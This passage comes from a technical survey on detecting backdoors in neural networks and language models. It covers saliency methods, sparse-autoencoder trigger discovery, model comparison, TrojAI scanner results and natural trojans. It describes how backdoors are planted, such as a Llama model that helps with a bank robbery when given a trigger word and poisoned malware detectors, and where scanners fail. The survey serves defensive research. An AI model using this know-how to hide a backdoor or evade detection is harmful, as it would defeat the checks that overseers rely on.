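Lin and colleagues and Nwadike and colleagues both knew where the trigger was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not. They studied spurious signals, features that accompany a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest children in a data set for estimating bone age. A network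 can learn this kind of shortcut the same way it learns a trigger.

The three signals were the tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They classed a network as relying on a signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them to the label linked to that signal, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and label. They tested saliency maps, concept scores, and influence rankings. A concept score, from a method called TCAV, measures how strongly a label depends on a concept the user has chosen. An influence ranking lists the training examples that most affected a prediction.

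When the test images contained the tag, the saliency maps marked it fairly well. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps also marked the tag for normal networks that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 on the same task and 0.73 to 0.81 on a dog-breed task. A saliency map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

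When the test images had no tag, nothing in the explanations suggested that one mattered. For three of the four saliency methods, the maps from networks that relied on the tag differed from those of normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user with a single suspect network has nothing to compare its maps with, and a map can't highlight a tag that is missing from the image. None of the explanations reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

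Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who did not know about the possible signals gave the faulty classifiers a median of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, so the explanations made them somewhat less confident but not enough to reject the model. Among people who did know, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

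*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown signals and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. Backdoors are probably a harder case than the ones in this debate, because a hospital's ordinary test images include some with tags but none with a trigger.

Attackers can manipulate explanations. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) shows that a network can be trained so that its saliency maps move to a place the attacker chose when a trigger is present, while its predictions hardly change.

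### Saliency in run-time filters

An attacker has to show the trigger to the system to use a backdoor, so an explanation tool that checks every input will receive an input containing the trigger. SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an incoming image that most influenced the prediction, then pastes that region onto clean images. If most of them change to the same label, the region is probably a trigger. Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, removes the influential region and fills the gap with an image generator so that the network can classify the repaired image.

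Both filters work only if the saliency map covers enough of the trigger, and Lin and colleagues warn that this makes cleaning inputs difficult. In their tests with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the 40-pixel square, restoring the original pixels in the highlighted region recovered only 13% of images. On ResNet-50, the same repair recovered every image with a square of that size in the corner. A running system would not have the original pixels to restore. An operator would therefore have to test the filter on the architecture in use.

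Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) object in *NeuronInspect* that by the time a triggered input arrives, it's too late to discover that the model is backdoored. This objection is strong for a buyer deciding whether to accept a model, but weaker for an operator who can block an image before anything acts on the prediction.

### Comparing maps across labels

NeuronInspect, which Huang and colleagues propose instead, needs only clean images. For each image, it computes a saliency map for every label. A backdoored network is sensitive to the place where the trigger would go, so the map for the target label should mark that place on every image, while the maps for other labels should change with the image.

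The method keeps only positive gradients. It uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, since a label's probability can rise just because another label's score falls. It then measures the total strength of each label's maps, their roughness, and how much they change from one image to the next. All three should be low for the target label. To measure the change between images, the method uses a threshold to turn each map into zeros and ones, then counts the positions where the maps disagree. For example, if two clean images give 1000 and 1000 for the target label, the count is 0, and if they give 1000 and 0010 for another label, the count is 2.

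NeuronInspect computes a weighted sum of the three measurements for each label and looks for an unusually low total, using Neural Cleanse's median test and cut-off of 2. On handwritten digits, networks with square triggers of one to 16 pixels scored between 3.64 and 6.67, and the method identified the right label each time. It took 3.8 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, it took 54 seconds, compared with 557.

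The clean digit network in this comparison scored 1.77, which is uncomfortably close to the cut-off, and one network is too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. The method also returns a suspected label without a trigger, so a buyer would still have to search for a trigger for that label to get evidence that anyone could check. It might be a quick way to choose which label to search first.

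Reese and colleagues describe a detector for backdoors in simulated agents that move through a world containing lava. For a set of ordinary situations, the detector computes gradients, which measure how small changes in what the agent observes would alter the score of each action and the agent's estimate of how well it is doing. A small network, trained on the gradients of agents known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies the agent. In one example, the backdoored agent lacks the negative gradients that keep a clean agent from walking into the lava.

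The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in one TrojAI round with such agents and, without retuning, 0.98 in another round with randomised environments. Weight statistics did almost as well on TrojAI's agents and did not require running them.

### Can people recognise what the tools show?

An auditor who gets a picture of a possible trigger still has to work out what it depicts. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested this at a conference on trustworthy machine learning. The organisers used one ResNet-50 network, trained on ImageNet, with 16 backdoors. Four triggers were patches, such as a picture of a clownfish. Four were styles, which redraw the whole image in a texture such as elephant skin or jelly beans. The other eight were ordinary objects, such as a fork or a doughnut, and the organisers kept four of these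 secret.

For the 12 known triggers, each team produced ten pictures or captions per trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. In an earlier test on the same network, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time with the best of nine methods. A team from the South Korean university UNIST did better by fine-tuning an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label.

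FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, combines trigger inversion with explanation. It first searches for a pattern that produces the target label, penalizing patterns that look like the target class. A model that matches images with text then describes the pattern in words, and a diffusion model uses both to draw a more realistic picture. With FEUD's pictures, 92% of people identified the clownfish trigger, but only 5% identified the elephant skin trigger, which is worse than guessing.

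The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain this gap, since the elephant-skin trigger worked on every image and the fork on only 31%. A clownfish has a shape that a search over patches can rebuild and a person can name, but a texture spread over a whole photograph has no such shape. Casper and colleagues report that, across the two tests, several methods have helped people find all of the patches and objects, while styles remain hard to find. They suggest that current tools may be poor at showing styles, or that untrained people may be unable to recognise them.

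The teams could use any means to guess the four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The UNIST team and TextCAVs found all four. FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three, and SNAFUE, an older method, found one.

TextCAVs returns words instead of pictures. It is a variant of the concept scores that Adebayo and colleagues tested, but it doesn't need example images for each concept. It trains a linear layer to convert representations from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, into the suspect network's activations. The word "carrot" then becomes a direction in those activations, and the gradient measures how much moving in that direction would raise the score for "drum", the carrot trigger's target label.

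Many concepts legitimately affect a label, so TextCAVs also scores them on a clean ImageNet network and looks for those that affect the label only in the suspect network. This fully automatic version needs a clean network for the same task, which many buyers lack. Without one, an expert can propose concepts and test them one at a time. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents its success in the contest as a sign that the method is useful for this interactive debugging.

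The contest measured how well a tool shows a trigger, not whether it can detect a backdoor. The teams knew that the network was backdoored and which labels were the targets. A scanner would have to check 1,000 labels, most of them clean, and would get a striking picture for many of them.

### Explaining the inside of a language model

In a language model, attention weights are a rough equivalent of a saliency map. Reese and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and a backdoor triggered by "CalatheaOrnata". The model declines to help someone rob a bank unless the trigger is present, in which case it agrees enthusiastically. They averaged the attention each word received across all 32 layers and the 32 heads in each layer.

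The reply attended strongly to the trigger, but also to full stops and the labels that mark each speaker's turn, even when the trigger was absent. Part of the trigger's high figure probably comes from how the researchers combined its seven tokens into one word. As with images, they could make this comparison only because they already had the trigger.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of many thousands:

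```
h ≈ b + f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + fₙ · dₙ      (most fᵢ are 0)
```

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Researchers usually label each feature automatically by having another language model describe the texts that activate it.

If a trigger is a topic, it may correspond to a few of these features. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods for finding them, all of which assume that the auditor knows the backdoor's reply but not its trigger. In the simplest, the auditor takes ordinary prompts, computes the gradient that would make the reply more likely, and ranks the features by how well their directions match that gradient. The result is like NeuronInspect's map, with features in place of pixels. In a more elaborate method, the auditor uses optimisation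 to find a small set of features that, when added to the model's activations, make it write the reply.

The tests used three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One model refuses any request about fruit. Another gives a fixed reply only if the prompt relates to both fruit and snow sports. The backdoors activated on 91 to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. For the fruit model, the simple method's two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. For the model with two conditions, the more elaborate method put both topics among its top three features.

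The third backdoor was a blind test. One researcher built the model, and another, who knew only the reply, had to find the trigger. The top eight features on the list included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and email. The second researcher wrote prompts with different combinations of these topics and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Going from the list to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

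These successes came under favourable conditions, since each reply was related to its trigger. For example, the fruit model's reply is that it won't answer because it doesn't like fruit. The method still found the fruit features when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer", but a reader of their report pointed out that the model had learned the full sentence in training. The researchers call the results weak evidence. Methods that did not use the reply were unreliable even on the simplest backdoor.

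The methods then failed in two more realistic tests. In the first, the team fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model learned to warn such people, and the auditor had to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. The top features concerned food safety, gluten and software errors, but none concerned peanuts. The second test used the ordinary Llama model and the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simple method's top ten features included one about Mars in only one of the three layers tested.

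In both tests, the more elaborate method found features that made the model give the right reply but had no visible connection to peanuts or Mars. Trigger inversion has the same problem when it returns an adversarial perturbation instead of a sticker.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An auditor who has a reference model does not need to know the reply. The auditor can run both models on the same text and look for features that fine-tuning has changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this on a model with the same year-based trigger as the sleeper agents that write insecure code. The flaw in this case is SQL injection, a common attack on databases. A crosscoder learns one set of features for the activations of both models together. The alternative, Diff-SAE, trains a sparse autoencoder only on the difference:

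```
ΔA(x) = A_fine-tuned(x) − A_base(x)
```

Kumar's work favours training on the differences between the two models. According to the conference's write-up of Kumar's talk (AI Engineer, 2026), the hypothesis is that a crosscoder has to represent all the ordinary meaning in the text as well as the effect of fine-tuning. A crosscoder has a limited number of features, so a small change such as a backdoor may not get one of its own. Subtraction removes most of what the two models share before training starts.

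Subtraction still requires triggered inputs. If no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and may leave little trace in the differences. A comparison on ordinary text would probably include a year such as 2024, which turns up in any large sample, but it would almost certainly not include an arbitrary string.

Investigators can also use this kind of comparison when they have already seen the bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selecting the features whose activations changed most. The paper covers misaligned answers, not hidden triggers.

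Khilar estimates that comparing models with a crosscoder requires running about 100 million tokens through both models and takes tens of hours on graphics processors, and notes that crosscoders can produce misleading features. Khilar's survey of related work also includes a method that needs less computation. It monitors activations along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. This method flagged 56 to 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms, but it can detect only behaviours that occur in the text it is calibrated on. In another experiment in the survey, a model trained to describe what fine-tuning had changed in its weights recovered none of 100 triggers.

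### What each approach needs and returns

Which tool to use depends mostly on what the defender already has. After an incident, running an explanation tool on the suspicious input is the quickest way to find a trigger, and testers can confirm the result by adding the part it highlights to other inputs.

| Approach | What the defender needs besides the model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, Grad-CAM, LIME | An input that contains the trigger | The part of that input that drove the output |
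| Saliency compared across labels | Clean images | A suspected target label |
| Gradients given to a classifier | Clean inputs and many models known to be clean or backdoored | A score |
| Sparse features | A trained sparse autoencoder, and either the backdoor's reply or a reference model | Topics that may be part of the trigger |
| Trigger inversion | Clean inputs and a list of possible targets | A working trigger, which may differ from the attacker's |
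| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The poisoned training data | Suspicious training examples |
| Weight analysis | Many labelled models, or the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | A score, or one word from the trigger |
| BAIT and Microsoft's scanner | A few ordinary prompts | The target text, or candidate triggers |

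## How well do scanners work on models they have not seen?

Developers usually test a scanner on models they built themselves or could examine while tuning it, so their results may not hold for unfamiliar models. TrojAI is the largest test that avoids this problem, because government evaluators built the models, kept the test models secret and ran the scanners themselves. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

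### Sealed scanners and hidden models

Most rounds covered one kind of model, such as traffic-sign classifiers. The evaluators gave the teams training models and told them which ones had backdoors, but kept a test set, and usually a second hidden set called the holdout set, on servers at NIST. Each team uploaded its scanner in a container, a single file with a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on the test models inside a virtual machine with no network connection and put the score on a public leaderboard. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

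If the teams had received the test models, a researcher could have examined the difficult ones by hand, and the score would no longer have measured an automatic scanner. Research code often needs its author to fix it, which is harder when the test is sealed, so NIST provided a separate server with a few public models on which teams could check that their containers ran.

Repeated submissions can leak information about a hidden test set, because a team can keep whichever changes raise its score. To check for this, the evaluators also ran the best scanners on the holdout set.

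Over the whole programme, they built 19,264 models for these sets. About 6,900 were small text models and 6,800 were image classifiers. There were also 2,600 models for security tasks such as recognising malware, 1,900 simulated agents and 900 object detectors, but only 194 large language models. The largest had 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

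### How the evaluators planted the backdoors

In image classifiers, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon or a photo filter. Many triggers were class-conditional, meaning they worked only on images of certain classes. To train this behaviour, the evaluators also put the polygon on images of other classes and left those labels correct. Some polygons worked only in one part of the image or in one colour, and a single network could have up to four triggers. In object detectors, a trigger could also make the model miss an object, move its box or report an object that was not there.

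To plant backdoors in the malware detectors, the evaluators changed a few features of harmless files and kept the correct label, "harmless". A model trained on these files learned to treat the altered features as a sign that a file was harmless, so an attacker could add them to malware to get it past the detector.

The evaluators left out models that performed badly or whose backdoor was unreliable, so the official results cover only reliable backdoors in models that perform well. In the first round with large language models, for example, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to score above 38% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The rejected and surplus models totaled another 28,235.

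Which scanner ranked first depended on the metric. In a round with PDF malware detectors, one team rounded all its probabilities to 0 or 0.92 and had the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of its submissions, which gave graded probabilities, had the round's highest ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

### Trigger inversion, round by round

Reese and colleagues report results for three teams that used trigger inversion, from Purdue University, the research institute SRI and Indiana University Bloomington. The table shows each team's ROC-AUC for each round where the report lists it.

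| Round | Models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| March 2021 | Review classifiers | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Review classifiers | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
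| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | – | – |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | – | 0.86 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | – | – |
| July 2023 | Agents, lava world | – | 1.00 | – |
| August 2023 | Agents, randomised lava world | – | 1.00 | – |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | – | 0.99 | – |
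| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | – | 0.71 | – |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Purdue's scores in the table stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 from June 2020 to February 2023, although the tasks kept changing. The teams had to do a lot of work to rebuild their scanners for each kind of model. Indiana's scores on the same rounds were often much lower, so the general method did not guarantee a good result. The table is also selective, because it covers only the 17 of about two dozen detection rounds in which, according to Reese and colleagues, inversion performed acceptably.

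The perfect scores on language models come from a test on 12 models. If half of them were clean, rating just one clean model as more suspicious than all six backdoored ones would have lowered a scanner's score to 0.83.

### Why inversion overtook weight analysis

Weight analysis was faster and often did better on small models. For example, the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues scored 0.99 in the September 2022 image round, where SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.86. On the object detectors of February 2023, however, Purdue's inversion scanners were the only ones to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.85. The best scanners from ICSI, a team that specialised in weight statistics, averaged 0.72. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds, and attribute the shift to weight analysis becoming less accurate as models grow.

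The evaluators also released fewer training models as the programme went on, to encourage more general methods. They released 1,104 for the second image round, about 120 for many later rounds and 12 for the first language-model round. A classifier that learns from labelled models can learn little from 12, while an inversion method needs labelled models mainly to set a threshold. The results of the rounds alone can't separate the effect of model size from that of the number of training models, although the controlled experiments on model size suggest that size matters too.

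How the evaluators made the models does not explain the shift. They trained most of the early image classifiers from scratch but fine-tuned the large language models from public ones. Fine-tuning makes weight analysis easier, whereas Reese and colleagues found that inversion did better on models trained from scratch.

### From perfect scores to near guessing on language models

The first language-model round was easy because both the trigger and the target were fixed phrases. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" had been trained on those words together so often that it completed the phrase whenever given "mercury". BAIT, Purdue's scanner, looks for this kind of predictable completion in the target.

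The evaluators then built backdoors that change a reply's content without fixing its wording. One model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product related to the question. Its advertisements went beyond those in its training data, so a scanner had no single target text to recover.

In the next detection round for language models, in October 2024, every scanner had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 on 136 test models, which is little better than guessing. Every scanner also had a cross-entropy above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. The teams had only 11 training models, so the low scores may partly reflect poor calibration and too little data, but the drop from the previous round was large. This round was the closest TrojAI came to testing scanners on flexible backdoors in modern language models.

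### Scanners fitted to one round

The evaluators tested whether scanners worked beyond the round they were built for. They took submissions from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the other two rounds' models. All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs, so the change was mild, but one team's scanners did well on the December models and poorly on both other sets. Purdue's early submissions also did poorly on the February models. Its later ones did well on February and August and reasonably well on December, so the team had learned to make its scanners more general. SRI's February scanners still did poorly on the earlier rounds.

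Scanners overfitted to the training models. In the February 2021 round, three of Purdue's early submissions did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to meet the round's goal. The evaluators found no sign that teams had overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions, because scores on the test and holdout sets were similar.

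Other researchers' results also suggest that a scanner that scores well on one collection of models may not score well on another. For example, K-Arm's accuracy was 90% on TrojAI's first round but 62% on its eleventh.

### How a model's training affects the verdict

NIST's evaluators also studied which models the better scanners got wrong. For each scanner, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether the scanner's verdict would be right. They measured how much each property contributed to the prediction. The table shows some of the differences they found in the share of correct verdicts.

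| Round | Easier models | Correct | Harder models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Trained for fewer than 4 epochs | 94% | Trained for 4 or more | 75% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Learning rate above 0.0000003 | 85% | Learning rate at or below this | 68% |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | More than 15 classes | 87% | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | Other architectures | 88% | TinyRoBERTa | 74% |
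| Three text tasks, January 2022 | Clean models and other triggers | 86% | Phrase trigger in a model that finds names | 32% |

The model's architecture usually had little effect, with TinyRoBERTa an exception. The scanners of September 2022 detected photo filters more easily than small patches, although filters often defeat Neural Cleanse. Reese and colleagues suggest that a change to the whole image is easier to detect than a subtle local one.

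The same model property often had opposite effects in different rounds. In February 2021, scanners had more trouble with networks that trained quickly, but in August 2022 they had more trouble with those that trained for longer. Less accurate models were harder to scan in February 2021, while more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. A buyer therefore can't apply a simple correction, and usually doesn't know how the supplier trained the model.

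The individual figures are also uncertain. In the February 2021 round, the evaluators had about 300 models to cover about 900 million possible combinations of the properties they could control.

A scanner's results also depend on its settings. The evaluators ran one scanner for PDF malware detectors hundreds of times with different values of one setting, and its scores varied more for the models it tended to get wrong. As a rough check, a user could repeat a scan with slightly different settings and give less weight to a score that changes a lot. For a scanner of object detectors, however, wrong verdicts occurred across much of one setting's range, so the evaluators could not find a safe range for that setting.

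### Combining several scanners

Combining scanners should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three scanners are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the scanners always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

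For each of the first nine rounds, the evaluators fitted two kinds of statistical model to combine the probabilities from the best scanners. A combination had a lower cross-entropy than any single scanner in all nine rounds on the test set, but in only five on the holdout set. In the question-answering round of September 2021, the best combination had a cross-entropy of 0.253 on the test set, against 0.307 for the best single scanner. Its cross-entropy on the holdout set was 0.483, against 0.399 for the best single scanner.

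The evaluators refer to the test results as training data, so they probably fitted the combinations to them, which would make the holdout set the fairer comparison. The scanners' errors were also far from independent. The average correlation between two scanners' probabilities was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round, and some pairs, many of them successive versions from one team, gave almost identical answers.

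In a separate experiment, the evaluators used random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, to combine scanners. Forests built from several teams' scanners did better than those built from one team's. This fits the explanation above, because scanners from different teams are more likely to use different methods and so make different mistakes.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

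An attacker does not always need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 20% of the time gives the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A weaker backdoor may need fewer poisoned examples and may also leave a weaker trace. Reese and colleagues add that in BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of attacks on language models, even backdoors with a low success rate made models much easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

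The evaluators tested this with models they had trained but left out of the official rounds. NIST has published many such models, and its catalogue entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that some may be poorly trained. For this experiment, the evaluators kept only models that did well on clean inputs.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, an official backdoored model had to score at least 0.75 on triggered inputs (from 0 to 1, measuring how well its answers matched the target). The weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators ran every scanner submitted by March 2024 on the models with weak backdoors, ROC-AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05. The scanners evidently did not depend on the backdoor working reliably, perhaps because a partly learned backdoor still changes the weights and outputs in similar ways.

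The result for language models was different. The evaluators took 12 models from the April 2024 round whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, and tested the four scanners that had scored 1.00 on the official models. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing, so a perfect score in the official round did not guarantee a good one on slightly weaker backdoors of the same kind. With 12 models these scores are imprecise, and a trigger that works less than 95% of the time can still work quite well.

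### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so an alarm in the competition was usually right. Among 1,000 models, half of them backdoored, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be right.

Now suppose the same scanner checks a public hub with 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. It finds 90 of the 100 backdoored models and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%, although its detection and false positive rates are the same as before.

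A flagged model is still about 18 times as likely to have a backdoor as a randomly chosen one. An unflagged model has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having one, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. A hub could use the scanner to choose models for closer inspection, but removing every flagged model would remove thousands of harmless ones.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first scanner's. In that case, 24% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. The correlations between TrojAI's scanners suggest that the real gain would be smaller.

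For half of its alarms on this hub to be right, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one clean model in 1,100. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, about half of them clean. A scanner that flagged none of the clean ones could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%, and then only 7% of its alarms on the hub would be right.

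## Why do scanners flag models that nobody attacked?

Some false alarms happen because the scanner has found a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures and may come to rely on the grass. Adding grass to a picture of another animal could then change its label, much as a sticker does in a poisoned network. A trigger-like weakness learned in ordinary training is called a natural trojan. According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), it can arise when clean training data contain a strong pattern that goes with one label.

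### Triggers in clean models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural trojans, or backdoors that nobody planted, in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused the model to assign the same label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. A planted patch in another ImageNet model was five times as large. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. The study attributes natural trojans mainly to the make-up of the training data, and also to the architecture and training procedure.

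A patch can change a label without revealing a weakness. If a picture of one bird covers 80% of a photograph of another, the network should change its answer. The study therefore counts a pattern as a weakness only if the model is otherwise accurate, the same change to the input makes the model give most images the target label, and a person would still give them their original labels. The definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose, so it covers planted backdoors too.

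Natural trojans resemble universal adversarial perturbations. These are faint changes, spread over a whole image, that make a clean network misclassify almost any image they are added to. A universal adversarial patch changes only a small area, but can change it completely. Neural Cleanse searches for this kind of patch, so a scanner has to tell natural patches from planted ones by size or success rate.

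A patch's success rate alone isn't enough to identify a backdoor in an object detector, because patches on clean detectors can also work more than half the time (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *ODSCAN*).

Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural trojans, a poor result for a defender who wants to find every weakness. A buyer who only wants to know whether someone tampered with the model would consider all 65 false alarms.

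### Natural trojans in TrojAI's image models

TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that might contain natural trojans. They took each team's best scanner and picked the clean models that at least half of these scanners got wrong. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean test models. The fifth round had the most, 36 of 252, while the second, eleventh and twelfth had no more than two each.

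*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the second round's 552 clean training models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The evaluators' count for that round is lower, but it includes only mistakes that several teams' best scanners had in common, and some of those scanners probably already filtered out natural triggers.

The evaluators then compared the models they had picked out with random groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which for images means training on slightly altered pictures with their correct labels. The models that scanners got wrong tended to have had the strongest version. In the fifth round, half of the models they got wrong had been trained on one of the 11 data sets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

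The result for adversarial training is unexpected, because TrojAI introduced this training in the third round partly to suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues saw a lower false-alarm rate in that round than in the second. Adversarial training may reduce natural triggers overall while making some clean models harder to judge for other reasons, but the evaluators did not establish a cause.

In a more direct test, they optimised patches of various sizes and positions for the clean and backdoored traffic-sign networks of the eleventh round, running each search from five random starting points. A large patch worked on most images in both kinds of network because it effectively became the main sign in the picture. Small patches that covered 5 to 15% of the sign, like the planted polygons, usually did worse.

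Some searches in backdoored networks rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those searches, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. No small patch on a sign worked on more than 80% of images, while planted triggers worked on almost all of them. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. That seems reasonable for the eleventh round, in which only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by most of the scanners, but the ImageNet patch that worked on 93.8% of images shows that 80% is not a general limit.

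### Shortcuts that are not patches

A natural trojan can also be part of the scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of site and learns to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

To look for such shortcuts, the evaluators compared a network's error rates on two groups of images of the same class, such as military sites photographed at different times of day:

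```
z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )
```

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the combined error rate. Suppose the network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 bases photographed in the morning and 4,000 of 10,000 photographed at other times. The error rates are 30% and 40%, and z is −6.2. With ten times as many photographs and the same error rates, z would be −19.5. A large score therefore shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small.

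They tried this on a network trained on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, the error rate between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times with a z-score of −14.3. They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result somewhat. They have not yet tested whether scanners raise more false alarms for networks with high scores.

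### Natural trojans in language models

Much less is known about language models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a natural trojan could come from stereotypes or accidental correlations in the training text, but they tested only deliberately poisoned models and a clean one for comparison. In one experiment, they compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions that gave condescending responses when a prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. Each poisoned model attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did. This result helps explain planted triggers but doesn't show how often natural ones occur.

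*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work that found exploitable, backdoor-like behaviour in ordinary models that process program code, and describes research on the subject as still limited.

### How Ex-Ray recognises a natural trigger

Ex-Ray is an add-on that checks whether a trigger found by another scanner works by imitating the real differences between two classes. Suppose a face recogniser distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses, and a scanner finds a patch that makes it classify Alex as Brian. If the patch has the same effect on the model as Brian's nose, the trigger is natural. If it acts on other features, someone probably planted it.

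ABS and Neural Cleanse both wrongly reported a backdoor in a clean traffic-sign network from TrojAI's second round. Two of the signs were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle, and ABS found a small patch that resembled one of the symbols. Ex-Ray is meant for cases like this.

Ex-Ray first finds out which neurons separate the two classes. It runs an image of each class through the network as far as a late layer and exchanges some of their activations. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose exchange turns each image into the other class:

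```
h( (1 − M) · g(x_V) + M · g(x_T) ) = T
h( (1 − M) · g(x_T) + M · g(x_V) ) = V
```

Here x_V is an image of the original class V, x_T is an image of the target class T, g is the network up to the chosen layer, and h is the rest. M is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, where 0 keeps the original activations and 1 fully replaces them. The search starts by replacing every feature map, which must produce class T, and then shrinks the mask. It uses many pairs of images so the result doesn't depend on one pair.

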